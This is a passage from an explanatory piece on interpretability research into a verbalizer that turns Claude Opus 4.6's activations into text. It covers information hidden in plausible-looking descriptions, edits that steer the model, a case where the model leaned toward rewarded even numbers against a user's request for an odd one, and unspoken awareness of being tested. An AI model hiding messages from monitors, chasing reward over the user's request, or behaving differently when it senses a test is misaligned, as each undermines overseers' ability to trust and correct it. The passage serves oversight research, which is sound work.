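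In ARC's subtler counterexample, the message is hidden in a choice between plausible stories, so it would survive translation. The verbalizer makes many false claims about the text, and the rate stays roughly flat during training. Removing a false claim harms reconstruction less than removing a true one. But false claims related to the subject help more than unrelated ones, so some of them seem to carry information about the activation. A description can therefore help the reconstructor without being accurate, even if no deliberate code is involved.

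The researchers also edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to a rabbit with references to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. This produced the intended change about half the time.

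A second edit is harder to explain as merely making a word more likely. The user asked the model for an odd number, but the model had seen that it would earn a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it choose odd numbers more often. The edit thus affected the model's decision through something related to the reward, without mentioning odd numbers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 represents its situation as a test when it doesn't say so, a question with no known answers to check against. They compared tests with real conversations, rewrote test scenarios to make them more realistic, and shifted the model's activations along a direction associated with being tested. In all three cases, how often the descriptions mentioned testing changed in the predicted direction. This held even for transcripts in which the model said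 almost nothing about being tested.

The first two changes affect the text, so someone reading the text could notice them too. The researchers expect that a language model with the full input would do well on their separate tests of how informative the descriptions are. Altering the activations is more informative, because a reporter that ignored them would have no direct way to detect the change. But a verbalizer could recognise the added direction itself and mention a test even if the model was not treating its situation as one.
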